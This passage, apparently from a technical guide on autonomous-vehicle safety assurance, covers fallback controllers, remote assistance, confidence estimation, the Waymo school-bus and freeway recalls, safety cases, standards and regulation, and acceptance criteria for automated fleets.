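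The system has to switch to the simpler controller while that controller can still keep it safe. A car at 17 mph needs 6.4 metres to stop, and if detecting the problem and switching take another 0.2 seconds, the process has to begin at least 7.9 metres from the obstacle. If a child appears 5 metres ahead, even a perfect fallback controller can't stop the car in time. The proof also covers only what the controller does with its inputs. If both controllers use the same detector and it misses the child, neither will brake.

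Zheng and colleagues therefore want perception to report "unknown" when it can't answer reliably. The planner can then distinguish an empty gap from one that perception can't assess, and slow down for the latter.

If the problem continues, the car should reach a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping. Stopping may be the best choice on a quiet street, but not in a freeway lane, in floodwater or in front of a fire engine. Pulling over first can also be dangerous, as the Cruise collision showed. The fault that triggered the alarm may also prevent a safe manoeuvre, since a car with a blinded camera will struggle to find a parking space. An aircraft on approach can't stop and has to climb away or land.

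*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for a nuclear inspection robot that patrols normally until radiation exceeds one threshold, then continues slowly. Above a second threshold, it halts and waits for somebody to retrieve it. This graded response is clear, but it leaves the robot where radiation is high, and anyone who fetches it by hand has to go there too. Retreating along the route it has just measured might be safer if its navigation still works.

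Engineers should choose the minimal risk condition separately for each kind of place and fault. On a freeway, that may mean continuing slowly to the next exit, if the sensors that still work are good enough for it.

### Asking a person

A stopped car can also ask for help, and Koopman thinks that robotaxis will need human assistants for a long time because developers can't train for every rare event. He lists four requirements for this safeguard to work:

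1. The car has to know when to ask, although learned models tend to be overconfident in exactly the situations they have not learned.
2. The assistant has to understand the situation, including what happened before the call. A person lying on the road may have tripped, or the car may have hit them.
3. The assistant needs enough time and enough control to solve the problem.
4. The company has to keep dangerous mistakes by assistants rare through training, qualification and monitoring, because the car often can't correct them.

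The operators describe a more modest role for their staff. Waymo writes in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its assistants answer specific questions and do not continuously watch the cars, which can reject the answers. About half of these assistants work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that only a US-based team for crashes and other incidents could move a stopped vehicle. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, likewise told Senator Edward J. Markey's office that its specialists only inform and advise.

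According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on seven autonomous vehicle companies, Tesla is an exception in letting its staff drive a car remotely, at up to 10 mph. All seven companies said their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. The report casts doubt on this, citing a Waymo car that passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer.

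Koopman's fourth requirement explains why the companies' assurance can only be partly true. A car can reject "proceed" if its sensors detect somebody in front of the bumper. But if it requests help because it can't tell whether a light is red, it has no independent way to recognise a wrong answer, so what the company calls advice works as a command.

The Senate report also criticises slow connections. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and one company's worst case was 500. In half a second, a car at 17 mph travels 3.8 metres, which matters a great deal if somebody is driving it remotely. For a stopped car that needs advice, the delay is small compared with the time the assistant needs to understand the scene, which Koopman says could be tens of seconds or longer.

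A more serious gap is that none of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles ask for help. Without that figure, outsiders can't judge how close the staff are to the kind of overload that followed the San Francisco power cut. Several companies said a car that can't reach an assistant in time seeks a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over. That plan assumes the car can manage the manoeuvre alone in a situation where it has just asked for help.

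### Updating confidence in a safety claim

Monitoring data can also correct what engineers believed before deployment. In Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), *CUBICS*, the method divides the ODD into situations, such as rain at night, and keeps a separate estimate for each one. If the component has succeeded *r* times and failed *s* times in a situation, the estimated probability of success is

(*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2),

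and the remaining uncertainty is 2/(*r* + *s* + 2). With no data, the estimate is 50% and the uncertainty is 100%.

The car's situation may be uncertain, so the method splits each new result among the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. If the car assigns 80% probability to rain and 20% to dry weather when the detector misses somebody, the method adds 0.8 failures to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. To get an overall figure, it weights the estimate for each situation by how often that situation occurs.

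Herd and colleagues tried this on a detector's results for people in a public set of labelled driving images.

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimate | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.01% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.05% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.5% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 8.3% |

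The poor result in fog is not apparent from the overall figure. The counts treat a distant pedestrian like a near one, so the 65% is a poor guide to how often the car would hit somebody. Herd and colleagues cite the fog result as a case where performance appears adequate but needs more testing. Yet the 95% interval for the estimate runs from about 10% to 44%, and even its upper end is well below the results for clear days. The estimate is less certain than this interval suggests, since several of the 22 people may come from the same image, but it is reason enough to keep the car out of such fog while engineers collect more data.

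Mislabelled cases also easily distort the estimates for rare situations. Suppose software wrongly labels 1% of the clear daytime cases as fog at dawn. That adds about 28 detections and 15 misses to the fog count, which raises the estimate from 25% to 51% and lowers the reported uncertainty from 8.3% to 3.0%. Proportional counting has the same effect if the car assigns a 1% probability to fog on every clear day. Herd and colleagues find that moderate mislabelling preserves the order of the situations, as it does here, but a safety claim may depend on the estimate itself. The method also gives old results as much weight as new ones, so it should start again, or at least discount the old results, after a software update that changes the detector.

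It is also harder to know when the detector has failed on the road than in the test, which used images in which people had already marked every pedestrian. If the camera misses a child on the road and no other sensor detects her, the system records no failure, and the estimate may even rise. Comparing the camera with the lidar reveals some of the camera's misses, and people can label a random sample of recordings to look for the rest.

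The updated estimate should then change the *assurance case*, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose attaching monitors to individual claims in it. If an assumption fails or confidence in a claim drops below a threshold such as 0.95, the software marks the claim as open again and links it to the log. They have built only the pre-deployment part, so the proposal still needs testing in operation. Reopening a claim doesn't itself change how any car drives, so a claim that the detector finds people in fog should come with an ODD restriction that takes effect as soon as the claim reopens, without waiting for the review.

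## Learning from incidents and checking that the fix worked

When a safety claim turns out to be false on the road, engineers have to find out why, change something, and show that the change removed the danger and not just one instance of it. This last step is often the hardest. Waymo changed its software in November 2025 because its cars were driving past stopped school buses, and a year later the US regulator opened an inquiry into whether the change had worked.

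### From one event to a tested fix

The work has six steps:

1. Save the sensor data, software version and messages to remote staff after every crash, near miss and broken traffic rule.
2. Identify the assumption that failed and the analysis that should have caught it.
3. Search the logs for other events of the same class.
4. Fix the system, and restrict where or when it drives until the fix is ready.
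5. Test the whole class, including cases that the developers did not use for the fix.
6. Watch for recurrence.

A team that investigates only crashes ignores most of its evidence. For example, if one in 200 close calls near rows of parked vehicles led to an injury (an invented figure), a team that studied only injuries would ignore the other 199.

Automatic triggers can miss events because they depend on what the car has recognised. A rule that saves the recording whenever the car passes a bus with its stop arm out won't fire if the software has classified the arm as folded. The team also needs complaints, police citations and randomly chosen recordings that people have checked. Austin's school district put cameras on all its buses in 2016, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, and those cameras caught the violations there.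 In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman gives the cameras as the main reason most reports come from Austin. The same problem could go unrecorded in a city without such cameras.

The second step should lead back to an entry in the register of assumptions, or show that the register lacked one. Naming the analysis that failed is also useful, because that analysis has probably missed other things.

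### The school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains how its cars came to break this rule. The software already had features to keep the car from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on. The existing features and the new prediction method each seem sensible on their own. A test would have exposed the problem only if it included a stopped bus and continued until the car moved off.

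On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near students who were getting off, and continued along the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo also dates its first known event to 22 September, but says the car slowed to 5 mph, so these may be two events.

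In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rising rate of such events and found the cause. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule, and all the affected cars had it by 17 November.

On 20 November the Austin school district, which had counted 19 violations since August, asked Waymo to stop driving during school hours. These were 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Four days later, NHTSA's head of defect investigations emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo refused the district's request, and by 1 December it had received its 20th citation in Austin, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). On 10 December Waymo filed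 a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the correction.

Austin ISD also tried to help with data. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it and the district had worked on "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions" (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that three other drivers passed the bus before the car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth driver passed. The bus's red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, but a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

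By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* (School Transportation News). *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) put Atlanta's count at six. It had risen to nine by late January, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026).

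On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has solved the problem. The agency wrote that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when the remedy was supposedly complete. According to The Straits Times, Waymo told Reuters that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. In December 2025, the company had claimed that the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

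### One broken rule, several causes

The documents show that Waymo's cars kept passing stopped buses after the update, and that on 12 January the car had stopped correctly before a person gave it a wrong answer. Waymo reports no collisions from the behaviour that led to the recall. The NTSB had not named a probable cause when it published its account in March, and NHTSA has yet to determine why the later incidents happened. The explanation involving the August release comes from Waymo.

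That explanation probably doesn't cover every case. Atlanta's count starts in May 2025, three months before the release. Waymo links 12 citations to the fault, but Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by 20 November. In the January event, the car moved because of the worker's answer. Waymo may therefore have removed the fault described in the recall while its cars kept passing buses for other reasons.

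Koopman asks whether the behaviour was old or new. If it was old, Waymo either didn't know about it or didn't act. If it was new, the miles its cars had driven before August provided little evidence about the newer software. The record suggests that some of the behaviour was old and some was new.

It is also unclear why the worker answered "No". Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writes that the passing vehicles prompted the car's question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. Those vehicles may have influenced the worker too, since several drivers ignoring a bus can look like evidence that nobody has to stop. If they misled both the car and the worker, the worker was not an independent safeguard.

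### Indicators for a single claim

When journalists asked about the buses, Waymo cited its record of twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That figure doesn't measure how often its cars pass buses. They could have passed ten times as many without changing it, as long as they injured no pedestrians.

A *safety performance indicator* is a measurement with a threshold, tied to one claim in the safety argument. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the team has to treat the claim as doubtful and investigate. The thresholds below are invented.

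| Claim | Indicator | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The car stays stopped until the bus's signals are off | Violations per 10,000 encounters with a stopped bus whose signals are on | 1 |
| Remote staff recognise active signals | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions about them | 1 |
| The car does not block buses needlessly | Unnecessary stops per 10,000 encounters with a bus whose signals are off | 50 |

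The third indicator guards against overcorrection. A car that stops for every bus would easily meet the first threshold, but it would obstruct traffic, the problem the features behind the recall were meant to prevent.

Thresholds also have to be consistent with each other. If the car asks staff for help in one encounter out of 20, then 10,000 encounters produce 500 questions. If staff answer one question in 1,000 wrong, their errors alone could cause 0.5 violations on average, half of the one violation allowed.

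Suppose the fleet meets 1,000 stopped buses a week. At the threshold rate, it would commit one violation every ten weeks on average. The chance of three or more in any given four weeks would be about 0.8%, so three in four weeks would be a reasonable trigger for an alarm. Waymo's 12 citations fell between 25 September and 14 November. If they were evenly spaced, the third came on about 4 October, nearly four weeks before the company decided to send out its correction. Waymo's engineers evidently monitored a rate of this kind, since its rise led them to the cause, but the company's NHTSA filing gives no threshold.

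### Counting stopped buses instead of miles

Waymo drives more than four million miles a week, so it drove about 130 million miles between the end of March and NHTSA's announcement on 9 November. If it had no citations in that distance, the mileage bound from earlier would put the upper limit on the citation rate at one per 43 million miles. This limit is nearly meaningless, because a car can break the rule only where a bus has stopped, and the summer holidays added millions of miles with few school buses on the road.

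The right denominator for the violation rate is the number of stopped buses that the cars met, which Waymo hasn't given. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the company mentions "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country, but a moving bus with its lights off might count as an encounter. Also, only buses with cameras reliably produce citations.

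For illustration, assume that Waymo's cars met 200 stopped, camera-equipped buses a week for 21 school weeks. If they committed no violations in those 4,200 encounters, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate would be one in 1,400. Showing that the rate is below the threshold of one in 10,000 would take 30,000 encounters without a violation, or about four school years. If people instead checked Waymo's own recordings of 2,000 encounters a week, it would take 15 weeks.

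The change in the rate is easier to estimate than the rate itself, because the assumed 200 buses a week cancels out if the real number stayed roughly constant. Austin recorded 19 violations in about 13 school weeks before 20 November 2025, or about 1.5 a week. With no citations in 21 school weeks, the upper limit is 0.14 a week, about a tenth of the earlier rate. If the fleet was growing, the improvement would be larger. The comparison would be invalid if the cars had started avoiding bus routes or if violations no longer led to citations.

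Just after the update, between 20 November and mid-January, Austin still recorded five more violations in roughly five school weeks, or one a week. The difference between that and 1.5 a week could easily be chance. So if the clean record since March is real, most of the improvement probably came from something after the November update, which Waymo's statement doesn't identify.

NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the update is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the period after the update was much longer. If, to use invented numbers, there were 40 incidents in the nine school weeks before the update and 50 in the 36 school weeks after it, most incidents would have come after the update even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than two-thirds. Fifty incidents would still be far too many if Waymo had claimed that the update solved the problem.

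Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers also requires knowing how often each encountered a stopped school bus. NewsNation reports that Austin had mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations since August 2025, of which 19, or about one in 350, had gone to Waymo. Waymo's cars did worse than average if they made up less than one in 350 of the vehicles that encountered the district's stopped buses. Koopman roughly calculates that they did perhaps ten times worse than human drivers, while Waymo maintains that they do better, but neither claim can be checked without the number of encounters.

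### How wide to draw the class

Waymo's freeway recall shows what can happen when a class is too narrow. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributed this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. It restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began lifting the restriction on 25 June.

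On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US 101. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the state then barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and that Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere. California's Department of Motor Vehicles stressed that these incidents followed corrective actions for similar ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Waymo replied that nobody was hurt in the US 101 encounters and that it was working with the state to resume.

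The table shows which events three possible classes would include.

| Class | Phoenix, April | Bay Area, May | US 101, November | Police vehicles, November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed ramps with signs | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| All temporary closures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if police can close a road without cones |
| All differences between road and map | Yes, unless the map included the closure | Yes | Yes, unless the map included the closure | No |

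The first class is too narrow, since a car that had learned every closed ramp in Phoenix could still drive between cones in California. The third is too broad in one way and too narrow in another. It includes repainted lanes and new speed limits, but handling those perfectly wouldn't show that a car can handle cones. It also leaves out the police vehicles, and a perfect map wouldn't help if the software ranked another hazard above staying out of the roadworks.

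The middle class is the best of the three because it follows from the claim that the car does not enter a part of the road that somebody has closed. The team can then sort events within it by cause, such as a closure that the car did not recognise or one that another priority overrode. Grouping events that one fix would prevent made sense for estimating how many kinds of surprise remain, but it is too lenient for judging whether a fix worked, because every recurrence with a new cause would count as a new problem. Under that grouping, the January school-bus event would not count as a recurrence.

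A search across claims can be useful as well. In the school-bus recall, and in at least part of the freeway recall, the software ranked another goal above stopping or staying out, and in the flooded-road recall the car detected the danger but did not stop. After the first of these, a team could have asked where else a competing goal might override a reason to stop, and tested a coned-off lane with a fast lorry behind the car. (This is much easier to suggest afterwards.)

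Some tests should come from places the developers did not use to tune the software. If they tune it on signs in Phoenix, for example, they could keep the Bay Area's cones for the final test. Waymo's remedy also slows the car when it detects that it may be in roadworks, which should limit the damage when the measures for keeping it out fail. A passenger told CBS News that his car had sped up in a construction zone in May.

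### Whether retraining removes a behaviour

Koopman warns that training a system on an edge case may not fix the system's behaviour in that case, and speculates that *end-to-end* learning is the reason. In an end-to-end system, a network learns to drive directly from sensor data, so there may be no separate rule about school buses for an engineer to correct. Developers have to find training examples that change the unwanted behaviour without changing the rest. This could be difficult in cases like Koopman's, where a school bus's stop sign applies only when it is extended and a crossing guard's sign applies only when it is held up.

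He cites a WIRED article from March 2026 about a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars. The case supports him less than it first appears to. Waymo describes the August fault as a problem of priorities, and the January event depended on a person's answer. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it was still "reviewing these learnings" from the joint data collection, so its cars may not have been trained on the data when the January violations happened. The absence of citations since March is equally consistent with successful retraining and with better instructions for remote staff.

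There is some evidence that targeted data helps. The network that Feng and colleagues trained to make simulated traffic more dangerous learned well only from the critical moments, as Liu and Feng's analysis would predict. But that network had one narrow task, so the result doesn't show that a driving system can learn about school buses without getting worse at something else.

Targeted data will probably reduce most failures but may not eliminate them. A developer could measure the effect by retraining two copies of a model, one with extra recordings of stopped buses and the other with the same amount of extra ordinary driving. Testers would then run both copies on buses and streets absent from their training data, and repeat the older tests to look for new mistakes. If the copy with extra ordinary driving failed 20 of 1,000 bus tests and the copy with bus recordings failed four, the bus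 recordings would clearly have helped, but the failure rate would still be 40 times the threshold in the table of indicators.

Until a fix has passed such tests, restricting where or when the system operates protects people regardless of what the model has learned. Waymo accepted such a restriction on freeways in April and May but refused one during school hours in Austin, where the school district's request covered just over eight hours of each school day. Koopman suggests less disruptive measures, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using the apps that track school buses to route around them.

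## Judging whether the safety argument is good enough

Before a company releases a vehicle or lifts a restriction, somebody has to decide whether the hazard lists, simulated failure rates, test miles and incident records show that the risk is acceptable. An *assurance case*, which regulators usually call a *safety case*, sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that others can check it.

An assurance case has four parts: claims, evidence, reasoning and assumptions. *Claims* are statements of what is supposed to be true. *Evidence*, such as test results, supports the most detailed claims. *Reasoning* connects those claims to the broader claim above them, and it depends on *assumptions* like those in the register. Weak reasoning is easy to overlook when there is plenty of evidence. For example, a thousand good test results on dry asphalt do not support a claim about all weather.

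### A small case for the parked row

The safety case below is invented. Its top claim is that the car hits at most five pedestrians per million passes along rows of parked vehicles on dry, mapped residential streets in daylight.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The car passes every gap at 10 mph or less | Speeds in 50,000 recorded passes | The software recognises every parked row |
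| Perception reports a person within 0.3 seconds of their coming into view | 600 simulated runs with a child-sized figure | The detector reacts to simulated images as it does to real ones |
| The remaining collisions stay below the limit | An estimate of 1.1 per million passes from importance sampling | Simulated people move like real ones, and the camera and lidar miss people independently |
| The analysis covers the hazards that matter | Guide-word tables, a control-structure analysis and test logs | The team searched for long enough |

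If the first two claims hold and the brakes can slow the car at 7 m/s², the car can stop within 2.8 metres, which protects anyone who comes into view further away. The third claim covers people who appear closer than that or whom perception misses. The fourth claim is necessary because the estimate includes only collisions that the simulator can produce.

### Four defeaters

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. Reviewers should look for defeaters deliberately, since the people who wrote the case usually want it to succeed.

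The simulator may be unrealistic. Suppose that on a test track, the detector takes 0.5 seconds to report a dummy, not the claimed 0.3 seconds. The team corrects the claim, which lengthens the stopping distance to 3.7 metres, and repeats the simulation with the longer delay. The estimate rises to 1.9 collisions per million passes, still below five, so the team has answered this defeater. The team would need a separate comparison to show that simulated children walk and run like real ones.

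The sensors may also fail together. The team tests both on the same 200,000 encounters and finds that both missed the same two people, so the assumption of independence was wrong. With 95% confidence, the joint miss rate is at most 31 per million encounters. If somebody steps out in one pass in 1,000, joint misses cause at most 0.03 collisions per million passes. The team uses this figure instead of the one it got by multiplying the sensors' separate miss rates, and accepts it as residual risk. It records who accepted the risk and after how many further joint misses it would reopen the decision.

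The operations staff then propose extending the service to rainy evenings. None of the evidence covers wet roads or darkness, so this defeater stops the extension. It also exposes a gap in the daytime case. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that a driverless car has to enforce its own operating limits, even when a downpour arrives on a day with a sunny forecast. The daytime release therefore has to wait until tests show that the car recognises rain and responds safely.

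Finally, the reviewers ask why the team stopped looking for hazards, and learn that it stopped because the workshop ended. They ask a second team to repeat the analysis without seeing the first list. The second team finds 24 hazards, including 20 of the first team's 30. If the teams' discoveries were independent, the second team found about two-thirds of all the hazards, so the total is about 36. The two lists contain 34 different hazards, which suggests that two are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

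Of the four hazards that only the second team found, one could kill somebody, so the release is on hold until the developers have dealt with it. The team also needs a rule for when to stop testing, such as five million further test miles without a new kind of serious hazard. Even then, the bound used earlier for clean records allows new kinds to appear as often as once every 1.7 million miles. Somebody has to explicitly accept that risk or ask for more testing.

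### What the standards ask about unknown hazards

Under ISO 21448, developers can stop reducing the unknown hazardous scenarios once the residual risk meets an acceptance criterion. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) list four principles for setting one in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. The criterion can require that the new system be at least as good overall as the existing one, that its benefits outweigh its new risks, that its risk be as low as reasonably practicable, or that it add very little to the risk of death people already face. They write that these principles ensure a risk no greater than that of a competent human driver or an existing system. That does not follow for "as low as reasonably practicable", because a team might do everything reasonably practicable and still have a car that drives worse than a person.

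Koopman and Widen object that ISO 21448 relies on developers finding enough of the scenarios before release, which may be impossible if hazards have a heavy tail. UL 4600 (third edition, 2023), a standard written specifically for autonomous vehicles, allows for substantial uncertainty at release. It requires safety performance indicators and a process for learning from operation, and provides long lists of prompts about unusual conditions. It also lets developers define what "safe" means in their case, so a reviewer should read that definition before examining the evidence.

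Developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, derive safety requirements for the learned component, argue that the data and model satisfy them, and plan for errors that appear in operation. Abbaspour and colleagues, of the chip maker Qualcomm, explain why the safety analysis should include components that the older standard for faults treats as uncritical. In their example, a system lets a supervising driver take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. The fault analysis gave unintended activation the lowest rating, QM, because the driver remains responsible. But if the perception system misclassifies a road as suitable, the driver may let go just when the car needs steering. The possible harm was severe enough, and hard enough to control, that ISO 21448 still required an assessment of the residual risk.

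The University of York has published two free guides to building a safety argument. AMLAS (2021) covers a machine-learning component from its safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment, and requires evidence and a written argument at each stage. For instance, developers have to justify that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. AMLAS starts from safety requirements already derived for the whole system, so it cannot compensate for a hazard missing from that analysis. SACE (2022) covers the whole autonomous system in its environment. It is the more useful guide for violated assumptions, because one of its stages requires developers to show how the system recognises that it has left its defined context and what it does next.

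### Where a safety case is compulsory

These standards and guides are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires them. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum voted for the same requirements twice, under separate international agreements from 1958 and 1998.

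Both sets of rules require a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence, and an authority or a designated assessor reviews it, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) add that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests, so the quality of the review matters a great deal. In September, delegates were still revising the guidance on how to interpret the rules.

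The regulation under the 1958 agreement, provisionally No. 185, is not yet in force. A United Nations treaty notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13 of the 62) object. The Emirati news agency WAM had earlier expected it to take effect within about a month of the vote (*New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), which conflicts with the notice. Countries that apply the regulation will recognise each other's approvals.

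The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, China and Canada, provides no such recognition. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country should begin its own process for adopting some or all of the rules, but can decline if it explains why in writing. 王 (2026) reports in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* that China had finished drafting a mandatory national standard by June 2026 and was approving it.

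The European Union already requires manufacturers seeking approval for a driverless vehicle to document that it is free of unreasonable risk and to have a safety management system. The approval scheme limits each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds requirements for automated valet parking so that the limit can be lifted for that use. A car that parks itself may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with road users who cross its path, including in tests where something hides them from view. However, the manufacturer specifies the smallest person its system can detect, so a reviewer should ask whether a child crouching by a bumper is smaller than that.

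US federal law requires manufacturers to report certain crashes and recall defective vehicles, but not to produce a safety case. The proposed SELF DRIVE Act would require one, and manufacturers would have to show that their vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver, according to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*. FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) records that a House subcommittee advanced the bill 12 to 11 in February. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety complained to Congress that the draft did not require companies to submit their safety cases routinely, Smart Cities Dive reports. Without routine submission, outsiders may see a safety case only after an accident. In May, a House committee advanced a separate bill containing a federal framework for commercial automated vehicles, according to the law firm Holland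 & Knight (2026).

### Three acceptance criteria and one fleet

Even when the evidence is excellent, reviewers can disagree about the decision because they have different ideas of acceptable safety. The invented figures below adapt a hypothetical from Koopman and Widen, in which automation halves total road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed.

| Serious injuries over the same distance | Human drivers | Automated fleet |
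| --- | --- | --- |
| People in vehicles | 80 | 10 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

If the criterion is lower average harm than human drivers cause, the fleet passes easily.

The result is less clear if the criterion is the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 defines a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable according to "valid societal moral concepts", which doesn't set a numerical limit. Koopman and Widen write that, in practice, the industry tends to check each hazard separately. Suppose the 40 pedestrian injuries come from ten hazards, such as gaps in parked rows, bus stops and driveways, with four injuries each. If the limit is five per hazard, the fleet passes. But if the analysts treat all ten as one hazard, "the car drives too fast past places where people may be hidden", the same 40 injuries are eight times the limit.

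Koopman and Widen propose a wider criterion, under which a system is acceptably safe only if it meets a set of constraints. These can include a limit on total risk, but others may require the system to obey traffic law, stay out of the fire service's way or limit the risk that a particular group faces. If one constraint is that pedestrians must not become worse off, this fleet fails no matter how many passengers it saves.

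The argument for such a constraint is that pedestrians bear the additional risk without having chosen to ride in the cars, but keeping the fleet off the road would leave 50 more people seriously injured. Koopman and Widen accept that constraints can reduce the total benefit and present their definitions as the start of a discussion. Somebody still has to decide which constraints apply and what to do if they conflict.

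A broad reading of "unreasonable risk" could cover the shift of harm to pedestrians without any new definition. Koopman and Widen reply that companies concerned mainly with compliance will choose the reading that costs them least. The ten separate hazards show how easily that could happen, so writing the constraints down seems better than relying on everyone to read the phrase broadly. The company can often change the car, too. If slowing down at gaps and bus stops cut pedestrian injuries from 40 to 15, the fleet would meet all three criteria, assuming the slower cars caused few new injuries and 15 was within the limit for the combined hazard.

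The UN rules already combine two of the criteria by requiring automated vehicles to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful person and to pose no unreasonable risk. In the US, NHTSA can act on a particular dangerous behaviour regardless of average harm, which is why Waymo had to recall its cars over how they drove around school buses despite its low injury rate.

### Putting a number on confidence

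Reviewers may agree on the criterion and still want to know how strongly the case supports its top claim. Some researchers calculate a figure for this. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, give every claim three numbers that add up to 1. One is the uncertainty, calculated as in the earlier pedestrian-detector example. With *r* favourable observations and *s* unfavourable ones, the other two are

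belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2).

In Herd and Heinemann's example, a detector found 2,334 of 2,440 traffic cones, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then increase the uncertainty by hand because the data set may be poor. Further formulas combine these values at each higher level of the argument, and counter-evidence can move part of the belief to disbelief. In a purely verbal case, by contrast, a defeater either refutes a claim or leaves it unchanged. They argue that their method shows which claims have little evidence and lets other people check every update.

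The cone example also shows how such a number can mislead. The 0.956 is roughly the probability that the detector finds a cone, but Herd and Heinemann use it as the degree of belief that the model performs well enough. The formula gives 0.956 whatever detection rate is required. If the detector had to find 99% of cones, about 24 misses would be acceptable, and the 106 actual misses would be overwhelming evidence against the claim. If it had to find 90%, the same result would be overwhelming evidence for the claim.

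In *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017), Graydon and Holloway of NASA found that supporters of these techniques usually presented an example with a plausible result instead of testing the technique in an experiment or against historical cases. They constructed examples in which the techniques gave implausible results, and concluded that the techniques needed further validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system.

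Two calculations of our own illustrate the problems with multiplying and averaging confidence. If an argument needs four independent claims, each with 95% confidence, multiplying gives 81%. A more careful team that divides the same argument into 20 such claims gets 36%. Averaging can overstate confidence. If confidence is 99% for 19 hazards and zero for one, the average is 94%, although the car has no protection against the last hazard.

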